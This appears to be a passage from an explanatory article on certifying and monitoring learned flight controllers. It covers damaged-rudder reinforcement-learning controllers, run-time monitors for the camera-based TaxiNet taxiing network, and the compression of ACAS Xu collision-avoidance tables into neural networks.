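# Real-time monitoring of learned flight controllers and adaptive learning after certification

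## Learned flight controllers and what certification fixes

A learned flight controller is a function that guides or flies an aircraft using behaviour learned from recorded data or in a simulator, whereas engineers write the equations and rules that a conventional controller follows. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which compute their outputs through chains of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions in between. A training program adjusts the constants in these calculations, called weights, until the outputs score well.

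In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that conventional approval methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system, which is difficult when the system learned its task. This creates two practical problems. The first is how to monitor a learned controller and explain its commands during flight. The second is what happens to its safety case, the argument and evidence behind its approval, when engineers retrain the network or it continues learning in service.

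### The control loop

Automatic flight control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's motion. The controller compares the measurements with the intended flight path and computes commands. Actuators, either motors or hydraulic jacks, move the control surfaces. The elevator pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons roll the wings, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. The aircraft responds, and the sensors measure again.

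Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to fly a small uncrewed aeroplane with a damaged control surface. All their results come from simulation. The simulated sensors supply rotation rates, airspeed, attitude, position and acceleration, and the network returns commands for elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The loop runs 25 times a second, so each cycle lasts 40 milliseconds, during which the aircraft travels 84 centimetres at its nominal speed of 21 metres per second. One pass through their simplest network takes about 14,000 arithmetic operations. A cheap processor does around a billion a second, so the computation uses almost none of the cycle and leaves time for other software to check the result.

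A learned component can sit at several points in this loop. In perception, it turns raw sensor data into facts about the surroundings, such as the position of a runway in a camera image. In guidance, it picks a heading, path or avoidance manoeuvre, and in inner-loop control it moves the control surfaces. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Errors are hardest to tolerate in the inner loop, because a bad command reaches a control surface within a cycle or so. Some designers therefore give the learned part only limited authority there. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a network adds a bounded correction to a conventional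 controller, and a filter limits how far and how fast the surfaces may move.

In supervised learning, one of the two main forms of training, people supply examples labeled with the right answers, such as thousands of images with the runway marked, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, describe the usual sequence, in which engineers collect and label data, split it into training, validation and test sets, and end with a model whose weights no longer change.

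Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy. The network tries commands in a simulator, collects a numerical reward, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever earned more. Marquis and Farhood's reward for position is, along each axis,

$$0.5\,e^{-0.37\,|d|}$$

where *d* is the distance from the path in metres. That gives 0.5 on the path, about 0.35 at one metre and almost nothing at ten. Further terms reward a steady attitude and penalise abrupt commands and commands close to the limits of a surface's travel. Nothing in the formula says what the rudder should do when the left aileron jams. The network finds some answer by trial and error, and the engineers learn what the answer is by testing it.

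### What an approval establishes

Vidot and colleagues reduce the European certification rules to one requirement, that a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For a learned component, the designer has to specify which conditions count as foreseeable, and this specification is called the operational design domain (ODD). For the small aeroplane, it might list steady winds of 3 to 5 metres per second with gusts, and surfaces jammed at up to half of their full travel, since those were the training conditions. The designer must also show that the training data represent the whole ODD. This is harder than defining it, and Vidot and colleagues count it among the main difficulties.

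Next, engineers classify the effect of the function failing as one of five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. The class determines the design assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect, and the DAL sets how rigorous the development must be. The same function can need different levels on different aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may suffice for systems whose failure could cause loss of control of a small uncrewed aircraft, but loss of control of an airliner is catastrophic and calls for level A.

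*Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from AVSI, an aerospace research consortium with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, points out that safety assessments assign no numerical reliability to software. A DAL is therefore not a failure rate. The assessments instead assume that a sufficiently strict process keeps design errors out. Much of that strictness lies in traceability, which means that every requirement leads to some code and every line of code leads back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements matters as much as tracing requirements to code, because it is how a reviewer finds code that does something nobody asked for.

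Certification produces an approved type design, which defines the aircraft in drawings, specifications and software. Each aircraft of the type must match this design, and the authority judges any later change against it. A learned controller's weights are part of that definition.

### Seven weights and three requirements

A toy example shows where traceability breaks. Suppose that a rudder function has three requirements: no rudder when the aircraft is not yawing (swinging its nose sideways), rudder against the yaw when it is, and never more than 10 degrees of rudder. A programmer needs two lines. One multiplies the yaw rate by a negative constant, the other clips the result at 10 degrees, and a reviewer can point from each line to the requirements behind it. Now take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

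$$u = -5\tanh(x+1) - 5\tanh(x-1)$$

Here *x* is the yaw rate in tens of degrees per second and *u* is the rudder command in degrees, both positive to the right, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network has seven parameters: two input weights (both 1), two offsets (1 and −1), two output weights (both −5) and a final offset of zero. It meets all three requirements. At *x* = 0 the terms cancel, so the command is zero. At *x* = 1 the command is −4.8 degrees, and it stays within 10 degrees in either direction at any yaw rate.

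The 10-degree limit comes from both output weights together. Changing the first from −5 to −4 lowers the limit to 9 degrees and weakens the response at *x* = 1 to −3.9 degrees. The aircraft also gets 0.8 degrees of right rudder when it is not yawing, and in a slow yaw to the right the rudder now pushes it further right. This one weight therefore affects all three requirements. Reversing the signs of the first neuron's input weight, offset and output weight leaves every output unchanged, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so a reviewer who sees only that −5 has become +5 cannot tell whether the behaviour has changed.

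An engineer can still do the algebra with seven parameters, but the simplest network that Marquis and Farhood trained has 13,897. Judging by the layer sizes, 7,044 of them belong to the part that would fly, and nearly all the rest belong to a second network used only in training. AVSI describes formal methods that can prove facts about the inputs and outputs of small networks. But such a proof concerns the function as a whole, and it does not show whether the network also does something that no requirement mentions. EASA, the European regulator, lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges in its concept paper on machine learning. In August 2025, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE (2025), was drafting guidelines for developing and assuring such systems and aimed to publish them in June 2026.

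### Frozen, updated or still learning

The approval covers one particular set of weights, so regulators treat a model very differently depending on whether and when its weights change. A frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned AI", keeps the same weights throughout operation. An in-service update replaces one frozen model with another that engineers have retrained on the ground. With learning in service, which the FAA calls "learning AI", the model changes its own weights while it operates. An aircraft with a damaged rudder shows why someone might want each of these.

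Marquis and Farhood's simplest network is frozen after training, during which control surfaces stuck at random moments. It receives a fault report, six numbers that encode which surface is stuck and at what position. The study assumes that a separate diagnosis function supplies this report. The network can respond in the cycle after it receives the report. With the rudder stuck at a fixed angle, the network kept the aircraft stable in every test, and the aircraft strayed at most 36.83 metres from its path.

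The researchers then made the rudder flutter for up to ten seconds, so that it jumped to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second. No training run had included this flutter, and the largest error rose to 159.91 metres. In one of the worst runs, the aircraft banked and pitched too far and climbed nearly 40 metres. In another flutter run with the same network, the aircraft gained height and over-corrected its turn, but returned to the path once the rudder worked again.

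Frozen controllers can still handle a fair range of damage. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, trained a controller for a jet entirely in advance, and it stayed stable in six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at −15 degrees and ailerons that had lost 70% of their effect. Marquis and Farhood improved on their simplest network by adding a second, smaller network that adjusts the main one according to the fault report, and the best versions kept the largest flutter error below 30 metres. This is still a frozen model, because the main network's effective weights change in flight according to a fixed rule, and the same inputs always produce the same commands.

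An in-service update would add the recorded flutter to the training data and send out a new network. That helps later flights but not the aircraft whose rudder is fluttering now. Retraining may also change every weight, which puts previously tested behaviour in question again. Marquis and Farhood explain how training on one failure can change shared weights in a way that worsens the response to another. They also found that performance varied unevenly with the rank, a setting that controls how rich the second network's adjustments can be. At ranks 32 and 64, the average peak error under rudder flutter was a little over 20 metres, but at rank 48 peak errors passed 150 metres. This is a single outlier, and it came from a change of architecture rather than data, but it gives little reason to accept the old network's test results for a retrained one.

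Learning in service is the only one of these that could adapt the controller to unforeseen damage during the same flight. The controller would compare the aircraft's predicted and measured motion, revise its estimate of what each control surface now does, and change its commands accordingly. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Kracke, Autenrieb and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind, which fit a local model of the aircraft in flight, and notes that the adaptation depends on the quality of the fit. In steady flight the surfaces barely move, so the measurements reveal little about what they do. Adaptive control laws, which retune themselves and are much older than flying neural networks, have the same weakness.

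A controller that keeps learning after certification can differ from the version that was approved. A hundred aircraft delivered with the same network could soon be flying a hundred different ones. AVSI lists "mis-learning" and the loss of configuration control (knowing exactly which version is flying) among its reasons for caution, and advises against adaptive learning altogether.

### What a monitor can watch

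A run-time monitor is a separate function that checks a controller during operation. It can watch four things, and the fluttering rudder would show up differently in each.

The first signs of trouble are in the inputs, so a monitor there looks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training and testing. Checking each reading against a permitted range may not be enough. For example, if the rudder flutters about its neutral position, every position lies within the range covered in training, and only the rapid sequence is new. To detect this, the monitor would need to remember the last second or two of readings.

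A monitor can also read the network's internal activations, the values its hidden neurons produce on each pass, and compare them with values recorded during development. AVSI calls this tightly coupled monitoring. It is hard to know which activations represent anything that matters to safety.

Outputs are easier to judge, because commands that stay at their limits or swing back and forth are suspect whatever produced them. The last thing to monitor is the aircraft's state, meaning its bank angle, height and distance from the path. This requires no knowledge of the network and catches bad effects from any cause, but only after the aircraft has begun to go wrong.

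A monitor fails if it raises an alarm while the controller is coping (a false alarm) or raises none in a dangerous situation (a missed detection). Detection delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm. All three depend on where the designer sets the threshold. Suppose the alarm sounds when the small aeroplane is 25 metres off its path, the error at which Marquis and Farhood cut training runs short. It would have sounded falsely in the worst of the fixed-jam tests, since the network stayed in control. A 40-metre threshold would have triggered no alarm in any of those 1,000 tests, but a fluttering rudder would then have longer to push the aircraft away before anything reacted, and each second of delay is 25 control cycles and 21 metres of flight. Whether the 25-metre alarm is false also depends on the surroundings, since it would be false over open fields but not with a radio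 mast 30 metres from the path.

A monitor checks the conditions the aircraft actually meets, including any that engineers did not think of when they planned testing before flight, and it can trigger a response while there is still time. AVSI also compares monitoring with testing, and adds that neither can prove errors are absent and that a monitor's results cover only the flight so far. Monitoring cannot make up for poor testing, because a controller that often goes wrong will keep triggering the backup. The backup must be able to fly the aircraft and is usually a simpler controller, in an arrangement called run-time assurance. The monitor must also be developed to a DAL that fits the hazard it guards against.

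A good independent check is hard to find for some functions. AVSI considers a network that classifies images for an autopilot. A monitor can use other sensors to confirm that the aircraft is keeping a safe distance from obstacles, but AVSI found no clear way to tell in flight whether the network has classified a given image correctly.

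## Monitoring a camera-based taxiing network in its context

A network that guides an aircraft along a runway is easier to check than one that classifies images, because its outputs are a distance and an angle, which other instruments can measure. Much of the published work concerns TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes a joint project with EASA in which Boeing also demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Most of the figures below come from a flight simulator, and the research groups used different versions of the network.

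### From camera image to steering angle

A camera on the aircraft's right wing points forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shrinks each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and uses only 32 hidden neurons, partly to make formal proof quicker.

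A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by random sampling, uses the rule

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

where *p* is the cross-track error in metres, *θ* the heading error and *φ* the steering angle, both in degrees. All three are positive to the right. The aircraft stops turning when the right-hand side is zero, so if the position estimate is always 2 metres too far left, the aircraft settles 2 metres to the right of the centreline. A heading estimate that is always 5 degrees too far left puts it about 3 metres to the right, since 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 ≈ 3. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Either error would break it, and the steering would look perfectly calm.

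Random errors are also a problem. In the *SAVER* test, the aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away from it, and had 100 metres to get within 1 metre of it, with a required likelihood of 90%. It did not meet that requirement when noise was added to every pixel.

Weather can cause much worse failures. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trained a network on images from clear mornings and simulated 20 taxi runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates were good enough until the rain began, but then degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

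The network can also fail in fine weather. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searched for starting positions that led to failures and examined the images from those positions. Near the edge of the runway, with the nose pointing outwards, little of the runway was in view. Mirror-image positions gave different views because the camera is on one wing. A designer would have had trouble guessing which marks on the runway mattered. In some images the network confused another runway marking with the centreline, while a tyre mark made so little difference in *Formal Analysis and Redesign* that the researchers dropped it from their tests.

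### Mapping the safe conditions with SYSAI

A monitor needs information about the conditions in which the network works and those in which it doesn't. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a 2022 paper by He and Schumann of NASA Ames and Yu of Boeing, uses a tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) to find these conditions. Each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes, so even a coarse grid of ten starting positions, ten headings and ten times of day would take about 50 hours. SYSAI instead fits a statistical model to the runs completed so far, predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and chooses the next runs near that boundary. It then refines the model with the new results and repeats the cycle.

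The researchers first varied the starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the cross-track error never exceeded a set limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Forty feet is 12 metres, eight times Boeing's 1.5 metres, but the comparison is a little unfair because many runs began well away from the centreline. Runs that started to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. The researchers suggest looking for the cause in the training data, the camera placement and the controller. The lopsided view from the right wing is an obvious candidate.

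They then varied the time of day. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network was trained only on images from 9 a.m. Images from before 9 a.m. were darker, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was visible on the runway.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, used this finding to set a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 local time. But they also report that performance drops after 14:00, and the earlier study put the limit nearer 13:00. The rule therefore allows at least half an hour of taxiing in light that the analysis found unsuitable.

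SYSAI also mapped the effect of dirt on the lens, simulated as a black square in the image. The square was harmless in many places but dangerous near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where the network may detect the centreline. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, acknowledge that SYSAI needs fewer runs than random sampling, but object that it requires the user to describe the boundary of the failure region with a chosen family of shapes. A monitor can check an ellipse quickly, but it will mislabel any dangerous area outside the ellipse and any safe area inside it.

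### What the monitor checks

The results of the analysis go into a run-time monitor called R2U2, short for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. It can run as software or in dedicated hardware, as Rozier and Schumann explain in *R2U2* (2017). For taxiing, it reads signals from the network, the camera software, the navigation system and the aircraft, typically once or ten times a second. It tests these signals against rules, of which He and Schumann list 28.

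Some rules limit the image's brightness and fuzziness and check for blocked areas. When there is dirt on the lens, a conventional algorithm locates the dark patch, compares it with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas and calculates a risk. The monitor responds only if the risk persists. Without the map, it would have to shut the network down for any speck above a certain size, even a harmless one.

Other rules cover the limits of the ODD, such as which runways and hours are allowed. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, consider this kind of monitoring for future air taxis. Flight tests in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) indicated that it can help both performance and safety. But a monitor can check only the limits it has data for. Dario, Chenevier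 and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, defined an ODD for a network that finds runways during landing. The ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but their dataset had no weather records, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

An image can be inside the ODD and still be unlike the training data. To detect this, Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image, and flagged it if any one of the four was extreme compared with the training images. Checking one property at a time misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes them into account:

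$$D(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here **z** is a list of measurements from the new image, **μ** is their average over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An image with brightness two standard deviations above average and contrast two below has a distance of 8.9. A separate limit of three standard deviations on each property would allow both images. The measurements can also come from inside the network, and then the distance reflects both the image and how the network has processed it.

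To estimate uncertainty, an engineer can train several networks from different starting weights and compare their outputs in operation. This assumes that the outputs will differ on unfamiliar images, but sometimes they don't. For example, five networks trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. may all make the same mistake about an afternoon shadow.

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a set of possible values, and labeled test images determine how large the set must be to contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a small robot on a simulated taxiway and divides the safe range of positions into five bands and the safe range of headings into three. If the set includes a band at the edge, the robot can be cautious even when the middle band is most likely. The 95% applies only to images like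 those used to determine the set's size, so a change in the weather can invalidate it.

The monitor can also compare successive estimates. At 5 metres per second and ten images a second, the aircraft moves half a metre between images. Even if it points 10 degrees off the runway direction, it moves only 9 centimetres sideways. A position estimate that jumps by a metre between images must be wrong. One that stays exactly the same for a long time is also suspicious, since the camera may have frozen. R2U2 has rules to detect both.

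Neither rule detects a steady bias, such as a heading estimate that is always 5 degrees off, so detecting one requires another sensor. He and Schumann include a navigation source such as GPS, though they do not count its measurements as verified. An ordinary GPS position may be several metres off, which is too inaccurate to confirm Boeing's 1.5 metres, but it can still show that an aircraft is near the edge when the network estimates that it is in the middle.

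### Rules with a time limit

A single bad estimate usually does no harm, because the controller corrects the steering at the next image. R2U2 therefore states many of its rules in temporal logic, a notation for how long or in what order conditions must hold. One rule from He and Schumann covers an aircraft that is already on the right of the runway and still heading right:

$$\neg\,\Box_{10\,\mathrm{s}}\,(p > d \;\wedge\; \theta > 0)$$

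The box means "throughout the interval", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Under this rule, the aircraft must not stay more than *d* metres to the right of the centreline with its nose pointing further right for 10 continuous seconds.

The short trace below shows how the rule works with *d* set to 5 metres and the interval cut to 3 seconds. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and its true heading is 2 degrees to the right throughout. The network gives one wrong heading, at second 3.

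| Second | Estimated offset (m) | Estimated heading (°) | Both conditions true? | Time true so far (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 2 | No | – |
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 5.4 | −1 | No | – |
| 4 | 5.6 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 2 | Yes | 3: alarm |

Without the wrong heading, the alarm would have come at second 4. That one bad reading reset the monitor's timer, so the aircraft travelled 15 metres further before the alarm. A designer can avoid this by counting how many of the last few readings were bad, but then the monitor will tolerate fewer harmless glitches.

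A more serious weakness of the rule is that both *p* and *θ* come from the network under test. If the network measures the aircraft's distance from the wrong marking and estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline, *p* > *d* is never true and the alarm never sounds. The rule can therefore detect that an aircraft is off course only when the network estimates its position correctly.

Temporal rules are also easy to get wrong. He and colleagues give a rule meant to raise an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts over 10 seconds:

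$$\Box\,\big((|\theta| > 10^\circ)\;U_{[0,\,9\,\mathrm{s}]}\;(|\theta| \le 8^\circ)\big)$$

*U* means "until", so on the usual reading the heading error must stay above 10 degrees until it drops to 8 degrees or less, which must happen within 9 seconds. Suppose an aircraft reduces its heading error from 11 degrees to 9 and then to 7 in two seconds. The 9-degree error is neither above 10 degrees nor at most 8, so it violates the formula as printed, and the alarm sounds even though the aircraft is correcting its heading as it should. The monitor's rules need testing on traces like this before anyone relies on them.

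### The same error in a different place

How long a monitor can afford to wait depends on where the aircraft is and how fast it is going. Take a runway 30 metres wide and an aircraft whose wheels are 2 metres either side of its middle. On the centreline, each outer wheel has 13 metres to spare. Now let the network's heading estimate be wrong by 5 degrees, so that the aircraft points 5 degrees to the right while the controller has it down as straight. If nothing corrects the steering, a wheel reaches the edge after

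$$t = \frac{13 - p}{v\,\sin 5^\circ}$$

seconds, where *p* is the true distance to the right of the centreline and *v* is the speed.

| True position | At 5 m/s | At 25 knots (12.9 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| On the centreline | 30 s | 12 s |
| 11 m to the right | 4.6 s | 1.8 s |

The same 5-degree error leaves half a minute in one case, where the 10-second rule would be adequate, and less than two seconds in another, where it would be far too slow. The higher speed comes from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which studies the risk of running off the side of the runway at 25 knots, in poor visibility, at dusk and on a wet surface. These conditions make the markings less visible, the images less like those from a sunny morning, and the aircraft slower to stop.

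A context-sensitive monitor can calculate how long the aircraft will take to reach the edge and subtract the time it needs to stop. The monitor can wait for more evidence when this margin is large, but it should respond to the first suspicious estimate when the margin is small.

Whether a rule applies can depend on the flight phase. One of R2U2's rules limits the speed to 5 metres per second. Because an aircraft must go faster on its take-off run, He and colleagues apply this rule only when the taxiing system is on and the aircraft is in taxi mode. Similarly, the monitor for a dirty lens should not respond to an image that is dark because it is night.

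Light and weather can determine which network should control the aircraft. In the 2023 conference version of He and Schumann's paper, the monitor may switch to a second network if it is after 11:00, the image has been too fuzzy for 10 seconds, and the second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. The waiting times keep the system from switching back and forth, but the 10-second wait also means that an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels 50 metres with a poor image before the switch. If neither network is suitable, a conventional backup takes over.

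These checks work only if the monitor has the correct context. Suppose the aircraft is 11 metres to the right of the centreline, and the monitor takes the aircraft's position from the network, which reports zero. Even with the correct heading from a compass, the monitor calculates that it has 30 seconds when it has 4.6, so it applies a looser limit when it should apply its strictest. Similarly, if the system wrongly records "take-off" during taxiing, the speed rule no longer applies. The clock rule is also fragile because it uses the time of day to estimate the sun's position relative to the runway, which also depends on the season, the latitude and the runway's direction. An hour that was safe in the simulated tests could have long shadows in December. A monitor should therefore take its context from sources that do not fail together with the network, and treat the situation as dangerous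 when those sources disagree.

### False alarms, delay and correlated frames

A monitor that is too sensitive will keep stopping the aircraft, and an aircraft stopped on the runway can be a hazard to the next one that lands. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists keeping the aircraft on the pavement and reducing unnecessary stops on the runway among its aims for a taxiing monitor.

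At ten frames a second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. Even if each harmless frame has only a 0.0001 probability of triggering an alarm, the monitor will raise about 3.6 false alarms an hour (36,000 × 0.0001).

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row before the monitor responds. If the frames are independent, the probability of *n* false alarms in a row is 0.0001 to the power *n*. This delays the response, and the delay grows quickly with *n* if the detector misses some bad frames. The table gives the average distance an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels before the monitor responds.

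| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour | Distance if every bad frame triggers an alarm | Distance if 70% of bad frames do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |
| 3 | 0.000000036 | 1.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 10 | practically none | 5.0 m | 57 m |

Requiring two flagged frames in a row looks like a very good trade-off, because it reduces false alarms to one in about 2,800 hours and the aircraft travels at most a metre further before the alarm. If ten in a row are required, a detector that misses 30% of bad frames takes more than 11 seconds on average to respond, and at 25 knots the aircraft would cover nearly 150 metres in that time.

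Frames a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because they show almost the same scene and whatever caused one false alarm is probably still in view. Suppose a patch of wet tarmac takes two seconds to pass out of the image, so that false alarms come in bursts of 20. At the same average rate of 0.0001 per frame, there are 3.6 false frames an hour, or 0.18 bursts. Requiring three in a row now leaves 0.18 false alarms an hour, or one every five and a half hours. That is five million times the figure in the table. The monitor would have to wait for more than 20 frames, or over 10 metres of travel, to filter out these bursts.

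Missed detections are also correlated. The 70% may mean that the detector flags every frame in seven out of ten dangerous scenes and no frames in the other three, where waiting longer would not help.

Engineers can deal with this by treating each taxi run, rather than each frame, as one data point. Sinha and colleagues point out that standard conformal methods do not give a joint guarantee over the correlated images of one run, and they adapt a method that does. They set the alarm threshold using trial runs in the new conditions, for example when an aircraft whose network was trained on American runways is about to operate in Europe. This needs far fewer examples than retraining the network, but those examples must include the conditions in which the network fails, so the guarantee does not cover failure conditions absent from the trials.

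### How well detectors recognise bad images

Recent tests on runway images show roughly how far real detectors are from one false alarm in 10,000 frames. Dario and colleagues trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They added three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second looked for extreme image properties. The third looked for images that this particular network gets wrong, which the researchers call out-of-model-scope inputs, by comparing values inside the network with those recorded when it had found runways correctly in training. The shares below are percentages of all test images.

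| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught just under half of the errors, but they also rejected nearly a third of all images even though the network had got them right. They accepted 59.2% of all images, and the network was wrong on 18% of those (10.5/59.2), only slightly below its 20% error rate on all images. The check on image properties did little better than chance, since the network was wrong on 21% of the images this check rejected. The check on internal values did clearly better, with errors on 38% of the images it rejected.

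The 10.5% that got through the monitors are failures on familiar-looking inputs. The aircraft was where it should be, the image had normal brightness and detail, and the values inside the network resembled those from successful cases. Not all of these errors would be dangerous, because Dario and colleagues used a strict standard. They counted a predicted box as wrong if its overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. They also chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle. Even so, they conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

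On altered images, the monitors' results depended heavily on the type of damage. With slight random noise, the check on image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network still handled correctly. With moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the same check caught less than a sixth of those errors. The monitor of internal values did worst under heavy noise, which was the greatest damage. The network failed on 82% of those images, and this monitor caught about one failure in 17. A designer most needs to know which kinds of damage cause errors that the monitors miss, and a single average detection rate would hide that.

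*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better score of 0.96 for a monitor on a network that locates the four corners of a runway. This means that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one 96% of the time. The researchers broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They separated patterns that appear equally often in images from all four of their sources, such as runway edges, from those typical of one source, such as a colour tint. The monitor checks whether enough of the useful patterns are present, and it reached this score using only 34 of the 512.

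However, the test was easy. The bad images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the monitor only had to tell whether a runway was there. Far smaller errors matter in a landing. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres, and their network's median error was 1.9 pixels. They did not test whether the monitor can detect when the network misplaces the corners by three pixels on a runway in plain view. The score of 0.96 also does not show how many errors the monitor would catch with the threshold set for one false alarm in 10,000 frames.

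A single bad estimate may have no effect on a taxiing aircraft, but a run of small errors may take it off the runway. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) measures the effect on the whole system. Without a monitor, TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway from 25.75% of the simulated positions and headings in one test case. A detector that slows the aircraft whenever an image looks anomalous reduced the share to 18.24%. A later detector, in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), reduced it to 14.83%. The extra computation slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles a second, so at taxiing speed the aircraft travels 20 centimetres per cycle instead of 15. That slowdown is worth accepting to prevent two failures in five, but the aircraft still leaves the runway from about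 one starting state in seven.

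## A collision-avoidance network with a precomputed safety net

ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first computed the best advisory for millions of situations, and later researchers proposed neural networks only to save memory. Engineers can therefore compare the network's output with the computed advisories before flight and store a correction for every error they find. A monitor for camera images has to detect errors indirectly, because nobody has a list of the right answers.

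### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu describes an encounter by seven values: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

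In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain how the system chooses advisories. The designers treat an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and penalise both collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then use an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score each advisory in each state, accounting for what is likely to happen next. In flight, the system looks up the nearest state in the table and picks the advisory with the best score.

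The complete table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still need over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted less than 120 MB so that the system could run on older certified computers. Their network needed 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states. Running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks that were about as fast as the table, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

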